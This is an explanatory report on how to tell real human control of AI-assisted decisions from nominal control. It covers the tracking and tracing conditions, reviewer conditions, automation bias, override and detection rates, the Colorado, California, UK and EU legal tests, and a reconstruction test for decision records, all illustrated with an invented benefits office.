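# Measuring whether human control of AI decisions is real: traceability, intervention, overrides and appeals

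## What separates real human control from nominal control

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system recommends or does and have the power to change it. Public agencies, hospitals, banks and employers use such systems to help decide about individuals, and they commonly say that a person makes the final decision. Lawmakers increasingly ask them to prove it. The claim can be formally true even when the person has no real control. A clerk may have the job title and the login but sign every case without ever changing one, because they lack time or information or because disagreeing gets them into trouble.

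Human control is meaningful when a system's decisions respond to human reasons and can be traced to a person who understood them and could change them. Under nominal control, a person is formally part of the process but has no real effect on its outcomes. The two look alike from outside because both leave a name, a date and an approval. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call nominal control "fictional human oversight" and warn that a recorded review may be weak evidence that the organisation could have noticed or stopped a harmful decision.

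In an invented example, a benefits office handles 10,000 claims a month. An AI system reads them and recommends refusing 1,000, but 200 of those refusals would be wrong because the claimants are entitled to the money. Five reviewers sign the decisions, and each can accept or change a recommendation before it takes effect. If they share the work evenly, each signs 2,000 decisions a month, including an average of 200 recommended refusals. Of those, an average of 40 are wrong, and nobody has marked which ones. The example covers only mistaken refusals, which cost claimants money, and sets no figure for mistakes among the 9,000 recommended grants.

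A person signs every decision the office makes, but may not control any of them. The vocabulary for discussing this difference comes from a debate about weapons.

### The origin of the phrase

The UK government had promised Parliament that the operation of weapon systems would always remain under human control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from a British group that works to prevent harm from weapons, objected that the promise was too vague. Under the Ministry of Defence's own doctrine, an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its sensors alone, without human approval, provided it properly assessed what the law of war requires. Even that aircraft would be under human control in a sense, since somebody always sets some parameters of a mission.

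So the group added the adjective "meaningful" and listed what it requires. The operator needs information about the target area, why the system suggested this object, and the effects of the attack. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Two years later, Article 36 (2015) added that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them.

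The original demand was for control over *individual attacks*, but people soon began leaving out that qualifier, as UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noticed. Without it, the phrase could mean control over the weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. The same confusion can easily arise in an office, where a manager who can switch the AI system off controls the system, but that doesn't mean that anyone controls the refusal of a particular claim.

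UN talks had taken up the phrase "meaningful human control" by 2014, but it still has no universally accepted definition (Liu and Xu, *Human-controllable AI*, 2025). In November 2026 the Red Cross was still urging states to preserve such control over the use of force (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026). The same week, the 128 parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition. The concept has also moved into automated driving and healthcare, where *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) finds that it still gives too little explicit guidance to the people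 who must apply it.

### Tracking and tracing

The most influential account of meaningful human control comes from philosophy. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an act when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper allows that process to include machines and derives two necessary conditions for such control.

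One proposed condition for real human control is tracking, which means that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which one test of knowledge is whether a belief would have been different had the facts been different. An image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies shows how tracking can fail. It did well on its pictures, but it had learned to detect the snow behind the wolves and would have labelled a husky photographed in snow as a wolf.

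Suppose the benefits system refuses claimants with a gap in their work record because most claimants refused in the past had one. Many of these refusals will be correct, but the system will also refuse a claimant whose gap was a long hospital stay, for which the rules make an exception. Tracking depends partly on how the system would decide cases that have not come up, so a log of past decisions cannot establish it. Testing it requires changing the facts of a case and checking whether the decision changes too.

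For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the reasons a system responds to must be human, but they may be those of designers or legislators instead of the person at the screen. That seems right for a benefits office, where the system should follow the rules on entitlement whatever a particular reviewer thinks of the claimant. They also accept the uncomfortable consequence that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, in order to gain an advantage, has meaningful control of it and is culpable for that reason. By the same logic, managers who deliberately set a benefits system to refuse too many people would be in control of it, so control makes someone answerable for a decision without ensuring that the decision is good.

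The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use who is in a position to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and who also understands that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even when nobody behaves badly. Programmers know the machine's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine. In the benefits office, the supplier's engineers might know that the system misreads irregular incomes, while the reviewers, whose names are on the letters, believe it handles them well. An organisation chart would not show that nobody meets both requirements.

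Tracing in this sense is more than traceability, which is the ability to reconstruct afterwards how a decision was made, by whom, on what information and for what reasons. Good records help to find someone to blame, but an office could keep perfect records of a decision that no one understood. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent the harm beforehand.

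### What the reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts with the person doing the overseeing and holds that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. It treats "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms and sets four conditions for it, which are individually necessary and jointly sufficient: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

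Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. This excludes what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or actions that the workplace ignores by default. A "reject" button would be a pseudo-option if it returned the claim to the same AI system and that system issued the same refusal.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. This knowledge need not be perfect, but a reviewer who sees a risk score and no payslips probably does not have enough.

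Sterz and colleagues say people have self-control when they can decide on any of the courses of action open to them and follow through. Drugs, severe lack of sleep and tedium can all destroy it. Their example of tedium is monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. A job that consists of signing 2,000 times a month could have the same effect.

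The last condition is that the person wants to do the job properly. A racist who oversees university admissions in order to push down applicants of colour has the necessary power and knowledge but still fails to provide real oversight. Ordinary incentives can also undermine this condition, even when reviewers bear the claimant no ill will. If they must file a report each time they depart from the system's recommendation, but not when they agree, some will approve recommendations they doubt to avoid the paperwork.

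Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. By that standard, a reviewer who had neither the time nor the file to see that a refusal was wrong is not morally responsible for it, even if they signed it. Sterz and colleagues also say that effectiveness comes in degrees and that "effective" means effective enough for the setting, but they leave open how much is enough. Anyone who builds a measure has to choose that threshold and defend it.

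### The Dagstuhl framework

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed. It judges effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. This framework came out of a meeting in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, where about thirty researchers from computing, psychology, law and philosophy worked on human oversight. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) records their discussions.

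The framework separates the task layer, which consists of the AI system, its users and their organisation, from an oversight layer that monitors it. The oversight layer usually needs to be divided further into real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs; systemic oversight, which examines many outputs together and can redesign or retrain the system; and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. These are roles, so one person may fill several.

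The division matters to the benefits office because the reviewers who sign off on individual decisions cannot see some errors. Five reviewers who each see a fifth of the files, one at a time, may never notice that the system refuses people with irregular incomes too often. An analyst with a month of decisions in one table might notice it in an afternoon, but cannot help a current claimant without a way to alert the reviewer.

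Gaube and colleagues also break monitoring and intervening into steps that can fail separately. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. To act on it, the overseer needs authority, skill and willingness, and the intervention has to be feasible without too much burden. Separating the steps is useful because different failures can lead to the same wrong refusal but need different remedies. If the hospital letter was missing from the file, the office needs a better file. If the reviewer never opened the letter, the cause may be the workload or the screen layout. If the reviewer read it but did not know the exception, the remedy is training.

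The framework was tried out as a written template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. This is evidence that the template helps people find design flaws, but not that an office that fills it in will harm fewer people.

### Automation bias and the two ways to be wrong

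Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Sterz and colleagues note that it is especially likely with systems that usually work, because people then have good reason to focus their attention elsewhere. When nothing bad happens for a while, the habit becomes what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness".

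Reviewers in the benefits office can easily come to rely too much on the system. Only about one in fifty of the files they see is a wrong refusal. When a reviewer approves one by mistake, nothing alerts them to the error, and the file looks exactly like the correct refusals they signed that morning. Seeing the recommendation first can make this worse, because people then tend to pick out the facts that agree with it. Sterz and colleagues mention the remedy of having reviewers form a view before they see the system's output.

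People also overrule systems that are right, often because they are too confident in their own judgement. No single rate captures both this error and the failure to correct wrong recommendations. An override is a human decision that departs from the AI recommendation or stops the system, and the override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers change. The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations they change, and the false-override rate is the share of correct recommendations they change. If 200 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, reviewers who reverse only those 200 have an override rate of 20%. Reviewers who reverse one in five refusals at random have the same override rate, but they leave about 160 wrong refusals standing and overturn about 160 correct ones.

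Detection cannot be calculated from ordinary records, because they do not show which recommendations were wrong. For the same reason, they cannot be used to calculate the true error rate, which is the share of all decisions of a given kind that are wrong, whether or not anyone challenges them. Among the office's refusals, this rate is 20% if the reviewers change nothing. The office does have an appeal rate (the share of adverse decisions that the affected people challenge) and an overturn rate (the share of appealed decisions that change on appeal), but these measure only what claimants do and what happens to those who appeal.

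### Evidence of conditions and evidence of results

Sterz and colleagues define effective oversight by whether the overseer has what control requires, while Gaube and colleagues judge it by whether it reduces harm. A training certificate, a working override button and access to the full file are evidence that the conditions for control are present, but organisations tend to offer them as evidence that control worked. Showing that it worked would require examples of wrong refusals that reviewers stopped.

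Reviewers with every advantage may still approve decisions out of habit. Wrong refusals may also be rare because the AI system is good, even if the reviewers add nothing. Kasneci and Kasneci note that when most outputs pass through an office unchanged, the reason may be a strong model or a ceremonial review. Comparing results with and without the human step can distinguish the two, and Langer and colleagues include this measure in their proposals for evaluating oversight. In the benefits office, 200 wrong refusals would go out without review. The reviewers' contribution is the number of those they stop, weighed against the number of correct refusals they wrongly overturn.

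It is worth checking the conditions for human control as well as the results, because results are slow to collect, need known right answers, and don't show what to repair when they are bad. A missing condition can be enough to show that control is nominal. If the override button does nothing, for example, nobody needs to measure how wisely people press it, but a working button shows very little about whether control is real.

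Put to the benefits office, the conditions and the results become five questions.

| Question | What it bears on | What would count as an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone reconstruct the decision? | Tracing | A record of who decided, on what information and for what reasons |
| Was there time? | Epistemic access and self-control; in extreme cases causal power | Minutes spent per case; time until a human action takes effect |
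| Could the reviewer say no? | Causal power, and intentions if saying no carries a penalty | An override that changes the letter the claimant receives |
| Did the reviewer say no when they should have? | Whether the conditions together produced a result | Detection rate and false-override rate |
| Could the claimant get the decision corrected? | Errors that the reviewer missed or could not see | Appeals that reach a person and change the outcome |

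Only the question of whether the reviewer says no at the right moment tests their judgement directly, and it is the hardest to answer. One way to answer it is to use seeded cases, test cases with a known right answer placed among a reviewer's ordinary ones. Intentions have no row because nobody can log them. They show mainly in what reviewers do when agreeing is easier than objecting.

The question about correction also involves the person affected by the decision. In her talk at the Dagstuhl seminar, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg listed human examination after a person contests an output as one of several forms of human involvement, separate from approving outputs or monitoring the system as it runs. It can catch errors that the other forms cannot. A reviewer with time, authority, skill and goodwill may still sign a wrong refusal because the hospital letter was never in the file,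 but the claimant has the letter and can supply it when contesting the decision.

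## What the law asks an organisation to prove

Under laws on automated decisions, human involvement can exempt an organisation from some or all of the duties that come with automation, provided its staff really took part in the decision. It can also be a duty in itself, requiring the organisation to supply a person who watches the system or reviews a decision when somebody complains. An organisation that wants the exemption has an incentive to claim human involvement in all its decisions, so a regulator needs a way to test the claim. Colorado has recently spelled out in some detail what evidence it would accept.

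### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 26-189, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, in May 2026. It replaced a 2024 law that never took effect. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a tool comes under the Act even if it only guides or assists a decision. The Act covers decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and public benefits, among others, and has no exemption for small organisations.

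The Act's main limit is that it covers only systems that "materially influence" a decision, meaning that their output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. An organisation can therefore fall outside the Act by showing that its staff reached their decisions without relying on the system.

In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law asked the public to choose between a strict and a lenient version of this test in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Under the strict version, an output with more than a trifling effect would be covered even if other factors mattered more. Under the lenient version, an output could be excluded if independent factors played a significantly larger role.

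Under both versions, the state would presume material influence whenever a score, recommendation or similar output concerned the individual, the decision maker reviewed it or saw only what it had let through, and the outcome agreed with it. The versions differed in what could rebut this presumption. The strict list included evidence that the decision maker had recorded a judgement before seeing the output, had never seen it, or had decided against it. Under the lenient list, someone with the authority and subject knowledge to make the decision had to independently review substantial other information that supported the outcome. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, suggested that businesses would find the lenient version easier to satisfy given how they work today.

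A reviewer who reads the recommendation, then reads the whole file and agrees, meets the lenient test. That reviewer would struggle to meet the strict one, because the recommendation may have influenced how they read the file. The lenient test establishes only whether the file could support the decision, not whether the reviewer would have reached the same decision without the machine.

The state chose the lenient version in an interim draft in October and adopted its rules on 19 November. Staney (2026) quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, written for recruiters. In the quoted wording, the presumption applies when a system produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the organisation reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". That wording does not mention agreement with the outcome, which the August versions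 also required.

The list of evidence that can rebut the presumption has grown since August. The adopted rules keep the independent review, the authority and the expertise from the lenient August list. They also include evidence that the decision maker had "the time reasonably necessary", which was on neither August list, and decisions that went against the output, which were only on the strict list.

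The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut the presumption.

In the benefits office, each of the 1,000 recommended refusals concerns a named claimant, and a reviewer sees it before signing. Under Colorado's rules, the presumption would cover all of them. To rebut it for one refusal, the office would have to show that the reviewer examined the payslips and letters, had enough time to do so, knew the rules on entitlement and could have granted the claim. A record with only a name, a date and an approval would not prove any of this.

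Staney points out that the presumption decides only whether the Act covers a tool, not whether anyone discriminated. An organisation commits no offence by leaving the presumption unrebutted, but it then owes people notices, explanations and a chance of human review. Some organisations will find that cheaper than documenting every decision, and they may accept that the Act covers their tool without ever finding out whether their reviewers have any control over the decisions.

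### Human review after a refusal

When a covered system contributes to an adverse outcome, Colorado's law gives the affected person a right to "meaningful human review", as far as that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, consider the relevant primary evidence, and have the authority to approve, change or override the decision.

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* sets requirements for human reviewers that an inspector could check. Where feasible, the reviewer should be neither the person who made the original decision nor that person's subordinate. The reviewer needs enough subject knowledge for the stakes of the decision. They must also be free from steering by senior management, be protected from retaliation, and work without help from the AI.

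The draft also listed the records to keep:

- the reviewer's identity, authority and training
- the times at which the review took place
- the primary evidence available to the reviewer
- the reviewer's access to the system's intended use, limitations, inputs and main factors
- whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output, with a written justification

An office that kept these records could calculate its review times and override rates with little extra effort, but not how often its reviewers were right.

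The draft defines a meaningful review as one that could change the outcome. In one example, a landlord's system advises against renewing a tenant's lease because of past violations, but investigators had cleared the tenant of some of them. Rerunning the software would not help because it never had that information, so the reviewer must read the tenant's evidence. In another, a shop's system refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer need only confirm that the system worked as designed and that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off. That check would not help the wrongly refused benefits claimant with a long hospital stay, whose case resembles the tenant's.

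The deadlines are the firmest part of the rules. According to Staney, the adopted text gives an organisation 30 days to explain an adverse outcome and the system's role in it, and 15 days to answer a request for more information. If the person asks for human review, the organisation must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. The August draft set the same limits for human review, but required the organisation to provide some of the further information immediately through a web link, or within ten business days by post.

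An organisation can refuse a review that would not be commercially reasonable. The August draft put the burden of proof on the organisation and listed seven factors, including the harm, whether it can be undone, the cost and the supply of qualified reviewers. The draft presumed that review was reasonable where the outcome was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules also set out when a company may decline a review.

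The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but according to Staney the adopted rules were not yet final on 3 December. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, after giving the organisation 60 days to correct the problem, and individuals gain no new right to sue. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI company xAI sued over the predecessor law in April 2026. A court order in that case suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Unless the ruling comes quickly, organisations will have duties in January that the state cannot yet enforce.

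### The dispute over the rules

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, objected most strongly to the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on its behalf that the trigger "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it", because the presumption by design covers a trained reviewer who agrees with the system on independent grounds.

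This objection has some merit. In the benefits office, 800 of the 1,000 recommended refusals are correct. A perfect reviewer would agree with all 800 and face the presumption every time. But a reviewer who signs without reading would also agree with those 800, so we can't tell the two apart from outcomes alone. The office has to produce further evidence because no one else has it. That means keeping a record of each review, which is a substantial burden at 10,000 claims a month.

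Other business groups wanted to narrow the Act. CCIA (2026), a trade association of computer and communications companies, preferred California's threshold, which covers technology only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. It also asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the Act where "a human retains full decision authority". But the five reviewers in the benefits office formally have full authority over every claim. An exemption based on formal authority would cover the arrangements in which human control is most likely to be nominal.

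SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, wanted businesses to be able to refuse human review of some high-volume decisions, such as credit card denials, if reassessing them would be commercially unreasonable and the disclosure stated the criteria. NetChoice, an association of internet companies, also wanted volume, cost and the supply of reviewers to be taken into account. High volume is a weaker reason to refuse review than it seems, because only people who ask get a review, and because a large number of decisions also produces a large number of mistakes. If one in twenty of the 1,000 refused claimants asked, the office would have 50 reviews to do.

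The complaint about timing is harder to dismiss. Crenshaw pointed out that the final rules would appear only shortly before they took effect, and asked for at least twelve months. The Attorney General's office had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but it had not defined the phrase, and the promise would not bind later decisions. The office had also not published a quantitative estimate of compliance costs. Crenshaw also complained that the human review rule was more prescriptive than the statute. That complaint is slightly at odds with the demand for certainty, because organisations that are free to design their own reviews can't be sure the design will comply.

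EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in calling the draft rules a positive step that still let organisations evade responsibility. Under the lenient definition, an office could attach a long file to every case, have the reviewer open it, and then argue that the recommendation played a much smaller part than the file did. The adopted rule on time makes this harder, because a reviewer who had two minutes could not have studied a forty-page file.

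### When overrides count as evidence

In a single case, an override is reasonable evidence of independence, because the reviewer evidently did not just follow the recommendation. But Colorado requires explanation and review only after an adverse outcome. If a reviewer overrides a mistaken recommendation to refuse a claim, there is no adverse outcome to defend. An override therefore helps the office defend an individual refusal only when the system recommended granting the claim and the reviewer refused it.

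An office might therefore cite its overrides in general as a sign that its reviewers think for themselves, which creates an incentive to produce some. Suppose managers make it known that they would like reviewers to change about 5% of recommended refusals, and the reviewers pick 50 of the month's 1,000 at random. On average, they will correct 10 wrong refusals, overturn 40 correct ones and leave 190 wrong refusals in place, while the log will show 50 overrides. Reviewers who want to avoid trouble can override only recommendations on small claims that nobody will query.

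The August draft's rules on human review created a similar incentive. They said that a full reversal "indicates that human review was meaningful", so a manager who reads them will know that a reversal is easier to defend than a confirmation. This doesn't mean that a confirmation is meaningless, and the credit card example ends in one.

Ignoring overrides would be worse, because an office whose reviewers had never disagreed with the system could then rely on training certificates and job descriptions to prove human control. It would be better to count an override only if the reviewer gives a reason, such as a hospital letter that the system didn't take into account. Reviewers can invent reasons, but an inspector can check them against the file.

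The presumption also gives offices a more useful incentive to have reviewers record their own view before they see the output, because it depends on the reviewer seeing that output before or during the decision. This practice also counters automation bias, and the strict August version listed it as evidence.

### California's test of human involvement

California's rules on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027, but they cover fewer systems. They apply only to businesses above certain sizes or levels of data use, and they do not cover public benefits, so they would not apply to the benefits office. The rules cover a system only if the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement.

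Zweifel-Keegan describes the three-part test for human involvement. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, examine it alongside other information relevant to the case, and have the power to make or change the decision based on that examination. Signing off on decisions does not count as human involvement unless the reviewer meets all three requirements.

California's test resembles Colorado's lenient list but puts more weight on understanding the machine. A reviewer might know benefits law well and still not know whether a risk score of 70 means a 70% chance of ineligibility or a place in the top third of claimants. A course certificate is weak evidence that a reviewer understands the score. The office could instead show reviewers several outputs and ask what each one means and what it leaves out. To show that reviewers analysed other information, the office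 would need records of what they opened and reasons that refer to it. The test does not separately require adequate time, although a reviewer could hardly analyse a file without it.

If the rules cover the system, the business must generally let people opt out and use another process. It does not have to offer this if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Some systems used in admissions or hiring only to assess a person's ability to perform are also exempt from the opt-out requirement, provided they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate.

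A business can therefore involve a person before the decision, which may keep the system outside the rules altogether, or have a person hear appeals afterwards, which may remove only the duty to offer an opt-out. A business that relies on involvement before the decision needs evidence about ordinary decisions, including those nobody challenged. One that relies on appeals must show that people can reach the reviewer and that the reviewer can change the result.

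### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's data protection law with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates or predicts things about a person.

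Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, including health data. The restriction could apply to the benefits office when a claim depends on a hospital letter. If the reviewer's involvement was not meaningful, the office could make the decision only with the claimant's explicit consent or under narrow legal conditions.

For significant, solely automated decisions, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement, so the test could become more exact without a new Act.

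In its draft guidance of March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said that spot checks do not count as meaningful human involvement. If the benefits system issued 1,000 refusals and reviewers examined a sample of 50, a machine alone would still have decided the other 950 claims. The benefits office should probably still take a sample, because it might give a good estimate of how often the system is wrong.

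The EU kept the older Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. European data protection authorities said in guidelines endorsed in 2018 that the article still applies if a human's involvement is only a token gesture. For the article not to apply, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Dutch judges have applied this test to Uber's treatment of its drivers.

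In a December 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to offer a contract. A company therefore cannot be sure of avoiding Article 22 by having a machine produce the score and a person at another company make the final decision. As in Colorado, the answer depends on how much the output influenced the person who used it.

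Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The Act also has separate duties on logging.

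The original Act set these high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 comes closer than the other tests to requiring oversight that works, because its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. But many of its requirements are for capabilities, which a supplier can demonstrate without showing that any reviewer uses them.

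### Conditions without thresholds

Each test calls for somewhat different measures.

| Legal test | What the organisation has to show | Measures that help to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado: rebutting the presumption | Independent review of other information, with enough time, authority and expertise; decisions against the output also help | Records of what the reviewer opened; review time; overrides with reasons |
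| Colorado: human review on request | A trained reviewer who considers the evidence and can change the outcome | Records of the reviewer and the reasons; days to complete; share of reviewed decisions changed |
| California: human involvement | A reviewer who understands the output, analyses other information and can change the decision | Tests of understanding; records of what the reviewer opened; overrides |
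| California: human appeal | A reviewer with authority to overturn the decision | Access to appeal; overturn rate |
| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | Meaningful involvement in the particular decision, or safeguards if there was none | Records for every case; review time; appeal and overturn rates |
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | More than a token gesture, by someone with authority and competence who considers the relevant data | Records for every case; overrides; evidence of how far decisions follow the score |
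| EU: AI Act Article 14 | A system that people can understand, disregard, reverse and stop | Working overrides; intervention time; seeded cases that test for automation bias |

These tests list conditions but contain almost no numbers. Colorado's law specifies the number of days for a human review but not how many minutes a reviewer needs for each case. The AI Act requires at least two people to verify certain biometric identifications separately, with some exceptions, but has no comparable figure for a benefits claim. None of the tests sets a minimum override rate or a maximum number of cases per reviewer.

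There are good reasons for the law not to set a minimum review time or a required override rate. A minimum of five minutes would be too long for checking a claimant with one employer and twelve identical payslips, and too short for one with three part-time jobs and a spell in hospital. Reviewers could also meet it by leaving the file open without reading it. A required override rate would encourage the random reversals described above, and the right rate would fall as the system improved.

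Because the rule sets no thresholds, much of what it requires can be disputed after the event. An office that gives its reviewers four minutes per case can call that reasonable, a claimant's lawyer can call it absurd, and neither can settle the matter by quoting the rule. To settle it, they would need to know how long a careful review of such a file takes and how many errors reviewers miss when they have less time.

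None of the tests explicitly requires a detection rate either. The benefits office could give trained reviewers full authority, complete files and adequate time, and they might still stop only 30 of the 200 wrong refusals. The office would have a respectable case under most of these laws, even though 170 people would be without money they were entitled to.

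## Traceability and how to test it

If one of those 170 people complained six months later, the reviewer would have signed about 12,000 decisions since then and would probably not remember this one. Traceability therefore depends on what the office recorded at the time. An office can test it by picking old decisions and trying to reconstruct them from those records.

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues in *Outlining Traceability* (2021) that traceability requires knowing how a system came to exist, what it was for and why it behaves as it does, as well as having a log of what it did. Kroll draws these requirements from AI principles and policy documents around the world, compares them with the tools available to practitioners, and finds gaps between the two.

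In the benefits office, a log might show that the system recommended a refusal after finding a 14-month gap in someone's work record. To learn why the system treats gaps that way, an investigator would need its training data, the instructions the office gave the supplier, the test results and the name of whoever accepted them. The office can record that history once per version of the system, but it needs a separate log entry for every decision.

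### What a decision record must hold

| Item | What to store | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The claim data and documents as they stood when the system ran | Later corrections hide what the system had to work with |
| Model version | The version, its settings and any written instructions to it | Nobody can tell whether an update has changed its behaviour |
| Output shown | The exact recommendation, score and explanation on the reviewer's screen | The stored score may differ from what the reviewer saw |
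| Material opened | Each document the reviewer opened, with times | A signature looks the same whether or not they opened the hospital letter |
| Earlier judgement | Any view the reviewer recorded before seeing the output | Nobody can tell whether the recommendation changed their mind |
| Final decision | The outcome and the letter to the claimant | A change on the screen may never reach the claimant |
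| Reasons | The facts and the rule that settled this case | An investigator has to guess |
| Person with authority | Their name, role and power to change the decision that day | A login identifies whoever clicked, who may have had no say |

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) would add the model's entropy, a measure of how uncertain it was between the possible answers, to the log. The paper examines safeguards that make reviewers slow down, or work without the prediction, when the model is uncertain. It warns that reviewers may then approve confident predictions without checking them, and recommends logging whether and why the human agreed. Many offices ask for reasons only when a reviewer disagrees. But the benefits office's wrong refusals go out when a reviewer agrees with the model, so it most needs the reasons for agreement.

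### Why the order of events matters

Suppose one reviewer opens the payslips at 10:02 and the hospital letter at 10:05, records a provisional refusal at 10:08, sees at 10:09 that the system also recommends refusal, and signs at 10:10. A second reviewer sees the recommendation at 10:02, signs at 10:03, and opens the same two documents at 10:08 to find something to write in the "reasons" box. Both records contain the same documents, recommendation and outcome, and possibly the same reasons. Only the times show that the second reviewer decided before looking at the evidence.

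The order also exposes simpler problems. A hospital letter that arrived on the 14th cannot have influenced a decision on the 12th. A reason added after the claimant complained is a defence of the decision, and may have little to do with how the reviewer made it. The software should record the times itself and save corrections as new entries, so nobody can overwrite the old ones.

Even if reviewers always enter their answer before seeing the system's recommendation, this is limited evidence that they decided independently. A reviewer who has learned that the system refuses everyone with a gap in their work record can predict its recommendation and enter the same answer.

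### The AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. Under Articles 19 and 26, both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

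The Act specifies in detail what logs must contain only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for benefits systems, so a log of inputs, outputs and error messages might satisfy Article 12 without showing whether a reviewer ever opened the hospital letter.

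Six months may also be too short. If claimants can still appeal in the eighth month, the office should keep the records at least until then. But these records contain health information and a minute-by-minute account of how employees work, so the office needs to restrict who can read them and delete them once it no longer needs them.

### The reconstruction test

An office can fill in every field in its records and still be unable to explain its decisions, so the test is to have someone try to explain them.

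1. List all decisions of the chosen kind from a source other than the AI system's own log, such as the letters sent or the payments stopped. Otherwise a decision that left no log can never enter the sample.
2. Draw a random sample. The benefits office might take 100 refusals from three months ago, when some appeals will have arrived.
3. Give each case to an assessor who had no part in it and does not answer to the team that did. The assessor may use the records but may not ask anyone for help.
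4. Have the assessor write down what information the system had, what it recommended, what the reviewer saw and in what order, who decided, and why. Time the work. If the office has kept the old version of the system, rerun the case and compare the outputs.
5. Interview the named decision maker before showing them the assessor's account. Ask what they examined, which fact would have changed the outcome, and what would have happened if they had disagreed. Then ask them to change the decision in a test copy of the system, and check whether the letter changes too.
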